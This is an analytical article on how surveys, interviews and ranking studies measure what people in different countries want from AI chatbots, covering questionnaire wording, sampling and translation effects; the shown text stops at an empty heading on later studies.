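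The participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with it, the company had a reasoning model, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the document's rules. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

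The 80% figure therefore measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI points out that a rule such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to different rankings. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, including on matters where the Model Spec gives no clear guidance. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement falls.

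The sample was also too small to compare most countries. Outside the United States, it averaged about 37 people per country. Even if they were a random sample, a national percentage would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and the difference between two countries would have a margin of about 23 points. The headline figure is for the whole sample, and OpenAI leaves what it calls "cultural divides" for future research.

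The company looked for possible rule changes in two ways. A reasoning model searched for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranker's judgements closer to the participants'. A researcher read the responses and proposed other changes. The researcher realised that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

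Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside because of principle or feasibility. They considered risks that no participant could have seen in a single conversation, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. This concern is reasonable, since someone can like a persuasive political message in one conversation and still oppose a tool that sends tailored versions to millions of voters. But the review also meant that the public made suggestions and OpenAI decided which to accept. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

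The same participants also rated reasons for preferring a reply, which rankings don't show. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each person rated six criteria for every prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add new ones. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Some criteria conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted an explanation of the Islamic context.

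The researchers score a reply by adding up points for the criteria it meets. Each criterion is worth its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one that 16 people rated at 8 on average adds 8 × 2 = 16 points. They divide the total by the highest score a reply could get. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

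In a follow-up on 140 of the prompts, 685 original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new replies. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring reply in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched more of the pairwise comparisons in the crowd's average ranking, about 75%, because averaging hides disagreement. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B in every pair, scores that always rank A higher will match only about 60% of individual choices but all of the crowd's rankings.

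The new participants' results suggest that the criteria also work for people who didn't help write them. But about ten new participants per country are too few to tell whether the criteria work equally well in Kenya and Japan.

Hitzig and colleagues also tested the scores on the replies from the original study, and the full set of criteria matched the crowd's ranking on 61% of pairs. OpenAI may have calculated its 80% differently, but it would be odd if a company's rules predicted people's preferences better than the people's own criteria did. The scoring method may be too crude, or the Model Spec Ranker may have owed much of its success to its training on human preferences.

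### What people ask for in their own words

Participants in both OpenAI studies judged prompts and replies that the company had prepared. PRISM, a dataset of survey answers and chatbot conversations, includes instructions that participants wrote themselves. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers included samples from the United States and Britain that matched census data. Participants were asked to imagine setting core principles for an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave. Their answers averaged 40 words.

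*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorts these answers into categories derived largely from Schwartz's theory of values. Truthfulness was the most common request (49%), followed by friendliness or care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%).

People meant different things by truth. Most just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the chatbot to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus. A few wanted it to state unpopular facts and objected to political correctness. A reply that reports what most experts believe would satisfy people who trust experts but annoy those who suspect experts of suppressing the truth.

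People also disagreed about whether chatbots should behave like humans and whether there should be restrictions on what they may say. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One wanted a chatbot to offer "a false compassion", while another found human-like AI "very creepy". Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions, 106 supported them and 38 opposed them. Many people also attached conditions, such as avoiding abusive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two replies cannot record.

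In the analysis, respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to want caution, which includes admitting uncertainty. Nordic respondents were 19 points more likely to want customisation, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale rightly call these results exploratory. They examined 13 values without prior hypotheses and used the same answers both to select which personal characteristics to keep and to test them, which makes chance patterns look more certain than they are. They suggest that scepticism about machines in German culture may explain the wish for caution, but they have no explanation for the other differences. Gender mattered about as much as some regions did: men were 12.5 points less likely than women to request friendliness or care.

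Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that PRISM's sample spans 75 countries but includes only one in Africa and two in South America. All the respondents used English, which may affect what people say, and people who do paid online tasks in English may not be typical of their countries.

Coding the answers also involved judgement. Two people who independently coded a tenth of them had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An answer of 40 words covers only what comes to mind first, so someone who does not mention honesty may take it for granted.

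People's choices did not always match their stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. People who want the truth may not notice when a chatbot gets something wrong, so a company that relies only on their rankings could make its chatbot less accurate.

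Interviews let people explain themselves at greater length. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool that conducts them automatically. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts a list of questions, researchers refine it, and Claude then interviews participants in their own language, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers.

Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help to do better work. When asked follow-up questions, people who wanted to be more productive often described a different underlying aim, such as more time with family.

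Most of the interviews were about hopes and fears for AI generally, but some people complained about how chatbots behave. About 12% of people worried that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable. A person can want a chatbot that both refuses less and flatters less.

Regional differences in overall feeling were fairly modest. In every country at least 60% of interviewees were positive about AI on balance. The share with negative feelings ranged from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. Particular wishes and worries varied more in relative terms:

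| Topic | Region that stands out | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wants AI for learning | Central Asia, 14% | 8% worldwide |
| Wants AI for personal transformation | East Asia, 19% | 14% worldwide |
| Worries about surveillance and privacy | Western Europe, 17% | 7% in East Asia |
| Worries about gaps in governance | Oceania, 19% | 12% in East Asia |
| Has no concerns | Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% | 8% in North America |

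Random error cannot explain most of these gaps. For the roughly 2,000 interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa, the margin of error on the 24% figure is only about 2 points. Selection is a bigger problem, because all the interviewees already used Claude, and Anthropic thinks its users are probably early adopters who are more excited than most people about new technology. Where few people use AI, those who do may be especially unlike their neighbours. A Ugandan entrepreneur who uses Claude to start a business is weak evidence about the hopes of Ugandans in general. The gaps may also exist because AI has not yet visibly affected jobs in poorer countries, which would be a difference in experience rather than in values.

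The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about ways AI could threaten them. The figures also depend on how Claude sorted the answers. Claude counted 27% of people as concerned about unreliability when it classified their replies to the question about worries, but 37% when it looked for the subject anywhere in the interview. If Claude interprets a reserved Japanese answer and a blunt German one differently when both express the same concern, the error will look like a regional difference.

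### Ethical principles and cultural limits

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia weigh one principle against another. It used a discrete-choice experiment, a method closely related to the conjoint experiment, which made participants choose, whereas open questions and interviews let people ignore a subject. Each participant imagined using AI in one of three settings (medical treatment, a bank loan application or education). They then made 11 choices between two AI systems, each described by four principles drawn at random from a list of 11. The descriptions were short phrases about the designers' intentions, such as "designed to be fair in operation".

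Overall, people most valued privacy, fairness and transparency, and cared least about sustainability and solidarity. Preferences differed between countries and between settings. The researchers used a statistical method to sort participants into four groups with similar patterns of choice. The largest group, with 47% of participants, had no particular preference except for responsibility, meaning that someone is answerable when a system causes harm. The researchers call this group ethically disengaged and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators. Some members may also have found it hard to compare eight short descriptions of principles at a time.

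The experiment gives a clearer picture of priorities within the sample than of national differences. The researchers used back-translation for the German and Chinese versions and corrected the problems they found. But they recruited Americans, Germans and Australians through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and Chinese people through another platform, Credamo. The samples also had different ages:

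| Country | Participants | Average age | Aged under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 246 | 42.0 | 30% |
| Australia | 150 | 36.6 | 51% |
| Germany | 228 | 33.8 | 61% |
| China | 205 | 32.5 | 67% |

Age alone could create a gap between countries. Suppose that in every country 60% of people under 35 and 75% of older people put privacy first. About 70% of the American sample and about 65% of the Chinese sample would then put privacy first, even though people of the same age had the same views. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people of similar ages. They cannot correct for the platform in the same way, because no Chinese participants came from Prolific and no Americans came from Credamo. Any difference between China and the other three countries could therefore come from how the two platforms recruit people. Comparisons among the United States, Germany and Australia do not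 have this problem.

Participants also had to choose between two systems that differed only in their ethical principles, so the experiment cannot show whether people would give up accuracy or pay more for the principles they preferred.

*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Google researchers on the narrower question of how generative AI should depict people's cultures. Between September 2024 and January 2025, 5,629 people in 13 countries responded. They picked the three social identities that mattered most to their culture, and their choices differed widely between countries. Religion or tradition was among the choices of 68% of Indonesians, compared with 32% of both Italians and South Koreans. The share choosing ethnicity or tribe ranged from 12% in Italy to 74% in Indonesia, and the share choosing education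 ranged from 11% in Indonesia to 60% in Italy. Italy's education figure may partly reflect the Italian word *cultura*, which can also mean a person's learning.

The survey then asked whether any parts of a person's culture should "NEVER be represented in generative AI tools". The share who said yes was above 20% in every country and at least 30% in most. It was 41% in Italy, 39% in India, 35% in Japan and Indonesia, 33% in Germany, 29% in France and 28% in Brazil. The 13-point gap between Italy and Brazil is more than twice the margin of error for samples of that size. The share who chose "not sure" ranged from 21% in India to 35% in Japan.

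Among people who said yes, respondents in every country named sacred practices and symbols. Those in Germany, South Korea and the United States mentioned historical traumas, such as slavery, while Europeans and Brazilians often mentioned music and art. One Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba and Carnival that ignore their context. This suggests that some people who answered "never" mainly fear a bad depiction and would accept a careful one.

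The respondents' ages make it hard to accept Van Liemt and colleagues' description of the sample as nationally representative. Every Nigerian respondent was under 35, as were about three-quarters of the Americans, and weighting cannot make up for the absence of older Nigerians. Cameroon had only 56 respondents, so the figure of 43% who said yes there has a margin of error of about 13 points. The survey was in English in India and Nigeria, which probably excluded many people with less education. A difference between Nigeria and Italy could therefore be partly due to comparing young English speakers with a broader range of adults.

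### Where the results agree and clash

Accuracy is the closest thing to a universal demand. It was the most common request in PRISM, and unreliability was among the leading concerns in virtually every region in Anthropic's interviews. In the Google survey, people saw inaccurate information as the main threat to how AI represents culture, regardless of how well they knew the technology. People who want accuracy can still disagree about who can be trusted to say what is true, and criticism of pseudoscience was one of the subjects on which OpenAI's participants differed from the company's rules.

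The importance of privacy changes dramatically with the method:

| Study | What people did | Result for privacy | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Wrote their own instructions | 2% asked for it | 49% asked for truthfulness |
| Anthropic | Discussed their worries | 13% were concerned about it or surveillance | 27% were concerned about unreliability |
| Carroll and colleagues | Chose between lists of principles | One of the top three of 11 principles | Not among the principles |

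The task is probably the main reason for such a large contrast, though the samples also differ. A list reminds people of privacy, whereas people answering an open question are more likely to mention whatever has recently bothered them, which for chatbot users is often a wrong answer. A company might give privacy little attention if it relied on the PRISM answers, but make it a priority if it relied on the choice experiment. It would be meaningless to compare how important privacy is to people in China in one study with how important it is to people in Nigeria in another.

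In several of the studies, people disagree about what a chatbot should be allowed to say. OpenAI's participants disagreed most with its rules on political and sexual content, and PRISM respondents argued both for and against restrictions. Both findings come from pooled samples, and neither shows that people in some countries consistently want a stricter chatbot than people in others.

The findings conflict most on culture. Zhang and colleagues found that traditional and secular values did little to separate countries, while van Liemt and colleagues found that the importance of religion or tradition varied by more than 30 points. Both can be right because the first team asked people to choose between answers to everyday requests, and the second asked directly about cultural identity. A person in India might want an AI image generator to treat a Hindu ritual with great care but not want religious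 advice when planning a holiday.

People's enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to the limits they want on it. Claude users in South Asia were about twice as likely as those in North America to have no concerns about AI, yet 39% of Indians in the Google survey said that AI should never represent some parts of their culture. The two samples were made up of different people, and neither is typical of India. But the same person could give both answers, because someone can be glad to have a chatbot without accepting everything it might produce.

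## Do wording and answer options change which countries look worried or hopeful?

The Pew and Gallup surveys of September 2026 gave opposite impressions of how the world feels about AI. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. Across those countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). That leaves roughly a fifth who were mainly excited or did not answer. Chalfant reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) that in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

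The pollsters asked different questions, which could have changed the level of worry (how many people look worried), the order of countries (which look more worried than others), or both. A company choosing chatbot defaults country by country would care mostly about the order. A journalist writing that the world fears AI is making a claim about the level.

### Three ways to ask about mixed feelings

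Pew Research Center varies whether "more excited" or "more concerned" comes first in the American version of its three-option question, but always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. Gallup asks a separate yes/no question about each of several feelings. The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey of 32 countries, has people respond to separate statements about excitement and nervousness.

| Pollster | Subject | Answers | Options for someone with mixed feelings |
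|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Increased use of AI in daily life | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | Pick the stronger feeling, or "equally" if neither is stronger |
| Gallup | AI | Yes or no to each feeling | Say yes to both happy and worried |
| Ipsos | Products and services that use AI | Agree or disagree with each statement | Agree with both |

The Gallup and Pew questions also cover different subjects. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot could tell Gallup that AI makes her happy but tell Pew that she is concerned about AI spreading into schools and hospitals.

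Even if the subject were identical, the same people could produce both headlines. Imagine 100 people who answer Pew's question much as people do in a typical country: 37 are more concerned, 41 feel both equally, 20 are more excited and 2 don't answer. A second pollster then asks them two yes/no questions, one about positive feelings and one about negative feelings. The 20 excited people report only positive feelings, and the 41 in the middle report both kinds. All 37 concerned people report negative feelings, but 20 of them also report something positive. The totals are

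positive = 20 + 41 + 20 = 81

negative = 41 + 37 = 78

Concern leads by 17 points on the first question and positive feelings lead by 3 on the second, although nobody has changed their mind. People who say yes to both questions add one to each total, so they don't affect the lead. Pew's format, by contrast, counts someone who is 55% concerned and 45% excited as simply more concerned.

Mixed feelings of this kind seem to be common. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. The totals alone show some overlap if they add up to more than 100%. For example, if 55% of people are excited and 55% are nervous, at least 10% must be both.

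Results also depend on which feelings the survey lists. If a pollster counts everyone who reports at least one positive feeling, adding another positive feeling to the list can raise the total but not lower it. A person who is concerned about AI may say yes to "worried" but no to "sad", so averaging her answers about several negative feelings would make her look less negative than asking only about worry.

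### What Gallup learned from 48 test interviews

Gallup originally planned to make people choose between answers. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes how the company tested draft questions through cognitive interviews, in which interviewers explore how people understand a question and arrive at an answer. In November and December 2025, it tested the questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including both users and non-users of AI.

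When interviewers asked what AI meant to them, participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out other technologies that use AI, such as search tools, smart home devices and systems that make predictions for businesses. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. People who answer a survey question about AI may therefore be thinking of chatbots, even if the pollster also meant medical scanners or credit scoring.

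Gallup tried to give participants the same idea of AI by defining it as enabling computers to do things that usually require human thinking, but this abstract definition confused them more than it helped. The final definition instead lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that Gallup chose to suit each country.

Local examples probably make the question easier to understand, but people in different countries then answer slightly different questions. If the examples in one country include a tool that was recently involved in a scandal, respondents there may report more worry for that reason alone. Using the same examples everywhere would not solve this, because a product that is familiar in Britain may be unknown to many people in rural India.

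The draft question about feelings was whether AI makes people "more hopeful or more worried" when they think about the future. It drew more thoughtful answers than the other general opinion questions, but participants resisted choosing between the two. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee but was uneasy about job losses in his country and afraid that AI might kill people. A British participant was worried about people early in their careers, though not very worried for himself. Another Indian participant thought AI might improve in future but found it dangerous now.

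Gallup therefore dropped the choice and adopted the separate yes/no questions. These let the Indian woman report both hope and worry, but not that her hope is much stronger. Pew's question would count her as more excited, but it would hide her worry. Neither format separates the British participant's feelings about himself from his feelings about other people.

Gallup's later results suggest that answers depend on whether a question is about the respondent or other people. Chalfant reports that in the 2026 survey, most adults who had heard of AI in 25 countries expected it to improve their own daily lives, but in only 18 countries did most expect it to benefit their country. Both counts come from the same survey, so a different date or sample cannot explain the gap.

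The interviews are good evidence that a choice between hope and worry leaves out things people want to say. But 48 people, about 12 per country, are far too few to measure how much the new format changed national results. Gallup also found that many people who knew of AI but had never used it gave reasoned answers, though it planned to keep checking during the full survey how well such people understood the questions.

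### Could something other than wording explain the conflict?

The two sets of 37 countries overlap only partly. Pew surveyed France, but Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said he had not yet seen results from France or Germany (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup plans to cover 140 countries eventually, and the share of countries where positive feelings lead could fall as it adds more of Western Europe.

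Still, the choice of countries probably isn't the whole explanation. Diego-Rosell listed the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as near the top for worry. Yet positive feelings led in all six, since negative feelings led only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. All six are wealthy, and Lippert found concerns about AI especially widespread in high-income countries, so it would be surprising if concern led excitement in Pew's typical country but not in countries like these.

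Timing is an even weaker explanation. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose by only two points in the year to June 2026, so a few months between surveys should not have mattered much in the United States. Opinion in other countries could have changed faster, but only a large and widespread change would turn Pew's result into Gallup's.

The survey mode (online, by telephone or in person) could affect the results. People may be reluctant to sound gloomy to an interviewer. They may also find three options harder to remember when they hear them than when they see them on a screen, which could favour Pew's "equally" option because it comes last. In the United States, at least, the mode does not seem to determine whether negative or positive views lead. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared one telephone survey with four online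 panel surveys, all using random samples, and negative views led in all five.

Gallup also asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it, a median of 81% across its countries. This could make a country look more hopeful. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

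But in a typical country this filter is too weak to reverse the result. In the imagined group of 100 people, 37 were mainly concerned and 20 mainly excited, a lead of 17. If 81 of them had heard of AI, leaving out the other 19 would erase that lead only if at least 17 more of those 19 were concerned than excited, for instance 18 against 1. That is implausible, especially since Pew found that in a few countries less aware people were less likely to answer at all.

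The filter could matter much more where few people have heard of AI, and it could therefore change the order of countries. Suppose that in two countries 30% of people who know about AI are excited, compared with 10% of people who don't. If 95% of people in the first country and 45% in the second know about AI, the shares of all adults who are excited are

first country: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 10% = 29%

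second country: 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 10% = 19%

A pollster would find a 10-point gap between the two countries if they asked everyone, but 30% in both if they asked only people who had heard of AI.

However, Pew's Moira Fagan said that people who had heard more about AI were also more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs, The News International reports. Leaving out people unaware of AI could therefore make a country look more hopeful on a question about excitement but more pessimistic on one about jobs.

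### How far wording moves a single country

The effect of wording on the level of worry is easiest to see in the United States, because so many pollsters have asked about AI there. In Pew's June 2026 figures, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected it to do more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

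Roser observes that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one, which leaves fewer to report a positive view. Quinnipiac's positive share was 25 points higher than Pew's, while its negative share was only 3 points higher. Perhaps many Americans who feel equally excited and concerned lean towards "more good" when they have to choose. The comparison can't prove this, since expecting good is not the same as feeling excited.

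Naming a specific danger raises concern further. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September whether they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Strong negative views are less common when the question is general. In an Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

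In all these results, more Americans are negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varies. A newspaper could accurately report that 9% or 34% of Americans have a positive view of AI, depending on which result it used. It would be a mistake to compare the 9% with the result of a "good or harm" question in another country.

### Which countries change places

The broad pattern across countries is similar in all three international surveys. Pew finds concern about AI most widespread in high-income countries, Gallup describes a "Paradox of the Worried West", and Ipsos finds more nervousness in Europe and North America and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. This agreement would be surprising if wording had large effects that differed from country to country.

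Individual countries are less consistent. On the three-way question in its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found concern highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. At the other end, 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). A 2026 poll by the research company Public First, described by GZERO Media (2026), instead asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The table compares four countries, but its Ipsos column gives results for whole regions, which may not hold for every country in them.

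| Country | Pew's three-way question | Ipsos's separate statements (region) | A different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Among the most concerned | More nervous | Among the most negative about AI's effect on society |
| Brazil | Among the most concerned | More excited | Among the most positive about AI's effect on society |
| India | Among the least concerned | More excited | Among the most positive about AI's effect on society |
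| South Korea | Least concerned | More excited | About 70% or more expect job losses (Pew, 2026) |

The United States looks worried and India looks hopeful on both questions, but Brazil moves from one end of the ranking to the other. Brazilians might have become more optimistic between the surveys, which took place in different years, but people can also worry about AI in daily life while expecting it to help their country develop. Using only one of the two questions would give a misleading picture of Brazil.

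South Korea's low level of concern partly reflects the survey's middle option, which was to be equally concerned and excited about AI. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, but even among those who had heard a lot about AI, only 39% were mainly excited. If no other group was more excited than that, at least 45% of all South Koreans chose the middle option or did not answer. Many of them could have said yes to a separate question about worry. In 2026, roughly seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades, as did similar shares of Australians and Americans. Unless concern had risen sharply since 2025, at least half of South Koreans expected job losses without being mainly concerned about AI.

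*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. South Korea fits that pattern, even though it was the least concerned country on Pew's general question. The job question has a different subject, so it is not a rewording of the question about excitement, but its results show that "worried about AI" is too vague a description of a country.

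### When a change of wording changes the order

The share of people in a country who look worried on a particular question can be divided into three parts:

share worried = country's average over many wordings + common shift + country-specific shift

The common shift is the amount by which the wording raises or lowers reported worry in every country. The country-specific shift is any extra effect the wording has in one country. When people in two countries answer the same question, the common shift does not change the gap between the countries.

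For example, if 50% of people in country A and 40% in country B look worried on one question, a new wording that lowers both figures by 15 points leaves A ahead, 35% to 25%. If the new wording lowers A's figure by another 12 points, A falls to 23%, below B. In the first case, the share of people who look worried depends on the wording, but A still looks more worried than B. In the second case, which country looks more worried also depends on the wording.

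An answer option can shift results more in one country than in another, even when people everywhere use it in the same way. Suppose that 50% of people in country A lean towards concern, 40% firmly and 10% slightly, while 60% do in country B, 30% firmly and 30% slightly. Without a middle option, B looks more worried, by 60% to 50%. If the pollster adds a middle option and everyone who leans only slightly takes it, A looks more worried, by 40% to 30%. Forced choices about self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because the results depend on how many people in each country would have treated the options as equal.

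When a survey asks about excitement and nervousness in separate questions, both will look higher in countries where people readily agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. General mood may also affect the answers. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the results from Egypt and Palestine may partly reflect elevated worry and stress there, but that Gallup's data cannot show how much of the feeling is specific to AI. Gallup could investigate this by asking the same yes/no questions about an ordinary technology, such as mobile phones. If Egyptians also reported unusual worry about phones, their answers about AI would be weaker evidence of concern about AI in particular.

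Modest country-specific shifts mostly reorder countries that were already close together. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between two countries then varies across wordings with a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 points. Two countries whose long-run averages are 5 points apart would appear in the wrong order on about 24% of wordings, compared with about 0.2% for countries 20 points apart. A ranking of 37 countries could therefore reliably show which are near the top and bottom but be nearly useless for telling the 15th country from the 20th.

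Comparing Pew with Gallup makes it hard to tell how large these shifts are, because the surveys differ in more than wording. A split-sample experiment would measure the shifts directly. In each country, the pollster would randomly assign half the respondents to each question, then check whether the change in wording moved worry by the same amount everywhere. With 500 people per half in each of two countries and answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two countries' shifts would be 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 500), or about 9 points. Ordinary national samples of 1,000 could therefore detect a reversal as large as Brazil's, but would miss many of the smaller shifts that change the order of countries in the middle of a ranking.

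## Does translation change the answers?

Translating a survey question rewords it, and the new wording affects only the countries that use that translation. Any shift in answers it causes therefore becomes part of the measured difference between those countries and others.

### How translators check a questionnaire

The traditional check is back-translation. One translator translates the English questionnaire into, say, German, and a second who has not seen the original translates the German back into English. The researchers then compare the two English versions. This catches omissions, such as a missing "not", and words with plainly the wrong meaning.

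Back-translation is much worse at catching words whose meaning is too broad. Suppose a survey asks whether companies should put "AI safety" ahead of speed. English distinguishes safety (the system does no harm) from security (outsiders can't break into it), but the German word *Sicherheit* covers both. A back-translator who reads *KI-Sicherheit* will probably write "AI safety", because that is the familiar English phrase. The two English versions will match, even though some German respondents will have taken the question to be about protection from hackers.

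Back-translation can also favour clumsy translations, because a word-for-word version is easy to translate back into the original even if it sounds odd. *Language as a Resource to Assess Cross-cultural Equivalence in Quantitative Management Research* (2011) argues that keeping as close as possible to the source wording often forces the source's meaning onto the other language.

Team translation, which the European Social Survey uses, relies on discussion instead. Two translators work independently, then discuss their drafts with a reviewer who knows how surveys work. Someone with final responsibility settles any remaining disagreements. If one translator wrote *Sicherheit* and the other wrote "protection against harm caused by AI", the mismatch would expose the ambiguity. The team then pretests the translation on ordinary speakers, who may misunderstand a sentence that every translator thought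 was correct.

When a language has no equivalent for an English word, even a good translation team has to choose between a familiar term that is too broad and a long phrase that is more explicit than the English. Gallup made a similar compromise when it named different AI tools in different countries.

Some researchers now use a language model to translate. For *REALITYTEST* (2026), British government researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The team wrote the scenarios in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 translated them into Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. A French-speaking researcher noticed that early drafts had lost their conversational tone, so the team told the model to write the dialogue as a native speaker would say it. The team also gave the model instructions about gender for Spanish, French and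 Hindi, because their grammar often requires specifying a gender where English doesn't.

The researchers back-translated all the materials and asked participants to rate them. Only 2.2% of responses gave the scenarios a low score for clarity, with no significant difference between languages. Awkward wording was a bigger problem:

| Language | Gave a high rating for awkward or confusing wording |
|---|---|
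| Chinese | 18.9% |
| Hindi | 13.3% |
| English, French and Spanish | 6.7% to 9.0% |

The English figure is a useful baseline because the English version was not translated. Some of the complaints must therefore be about the scenarios themselves, and translation could account for perhaps 10 to 12 points of the Chinese figure.

Participants saw only one version, however, so they could judge whether it was awkward but not whether it was accurate. A smooth sentence containing *Sicherheit* would have scored well. Machine back-translation can also miss errors, because a model that mistranslates a phrase in one direction may make the matching mistake on the way back.

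In this case, translation probably distorted the main results little. Some participants asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, while others set it a task or asked about its personal life. Knowing a participant's language improved predictions of which approach they would take by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for knowing the scenario. Serious translation errors should have made language a better predictor, unless they cancelled out real differences between the speakers.

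### Why language and country are hard to separate

Nearly everyone who answers a survey in Japanese lives in Japan, and nearly everyone in Japan answers in Japanese, so a larger sample won't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country.

Language can affect answers in three ways, and testing each one requires a different comparison. The translation may be poor. The language may also bring certain norms to mind, which is called cultural accommodation. For example, a student in Hong Kong might give more deferential answers in Chinese than in English, even if both versions were perfect. Finally, people may answer differently in any language that is foreign to them.

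| Cause | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor translation | The shift changes when someone else translates the question | Use two independent translations into the same language |
| Norms linked to a language | Everyone who uses the language shifts in the same direction | Assign native speakers of both languages to each language |
| Answering in a foreign language | Both groups shift in the same direction when they leave their native language | The same crossed design |

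The basic method is to recruit bilingual people and randomly assign each one a questionnaire language. The groups then have the same cultural background on average, so a difference between them larger than chance must come from the language of the questionnaire. But if all the participants share a native language, researchers can't separate the three causes. They need a second group whose native and foreign languages are reversed.

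### The footbridge in a foreign language

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used this method to ask whether people would push the man in the footbridge dilemma. Its first experiment randomly assigned 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel to their native language or a foreign one. The share willing to push the man was 20% in the native language and 33% in the foreign one. Part of this gap came from a very large difference among 18 people in Israel, but without them the figures were still 21% and 31%.

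The second experiment included 725 students who were native speakers of Spanish or English and had learned the other language. The percentages who would push the man were:

| Native language | Answered in Spanish | Answered in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

The four figures make it possible to separate the effect of a foreign language from the effect of Spanish or English as such:

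foreign language effect = (47 + 40)/2 − (19 + 18)/2 = 25 points

English compared with Spanish = (47 + 18)/2 − (19 + 40)/2 = 3 points

Using a foreign language affected the answers. The margin of error on the second result is at least 6 points, so there is no clear sign that English or Spanish in itself also affected them, whether through translation or associated norms.

An English-only survey would have greatly exaggerated the difference between these two groups. They differed by 1 point when each answered in its native language, but when both answered in English, the Spanish speakers appeared 29 points more willing to sacrifice the man.

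Random answering cannot explain the increase. To raise the share from 18% to 44%, about 81% of the students using a foreign language would have had to answer at random. In the switch dilemma, which involves no pushing, that much random answering would have lowered the share accepting the sacrifice from 81% to about 56%, but 80% accepted it.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the second experiment, all the students in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes may have contributed to the effect. The effect was half as large in the first experiment, which assigned people individually.

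### What later studies found

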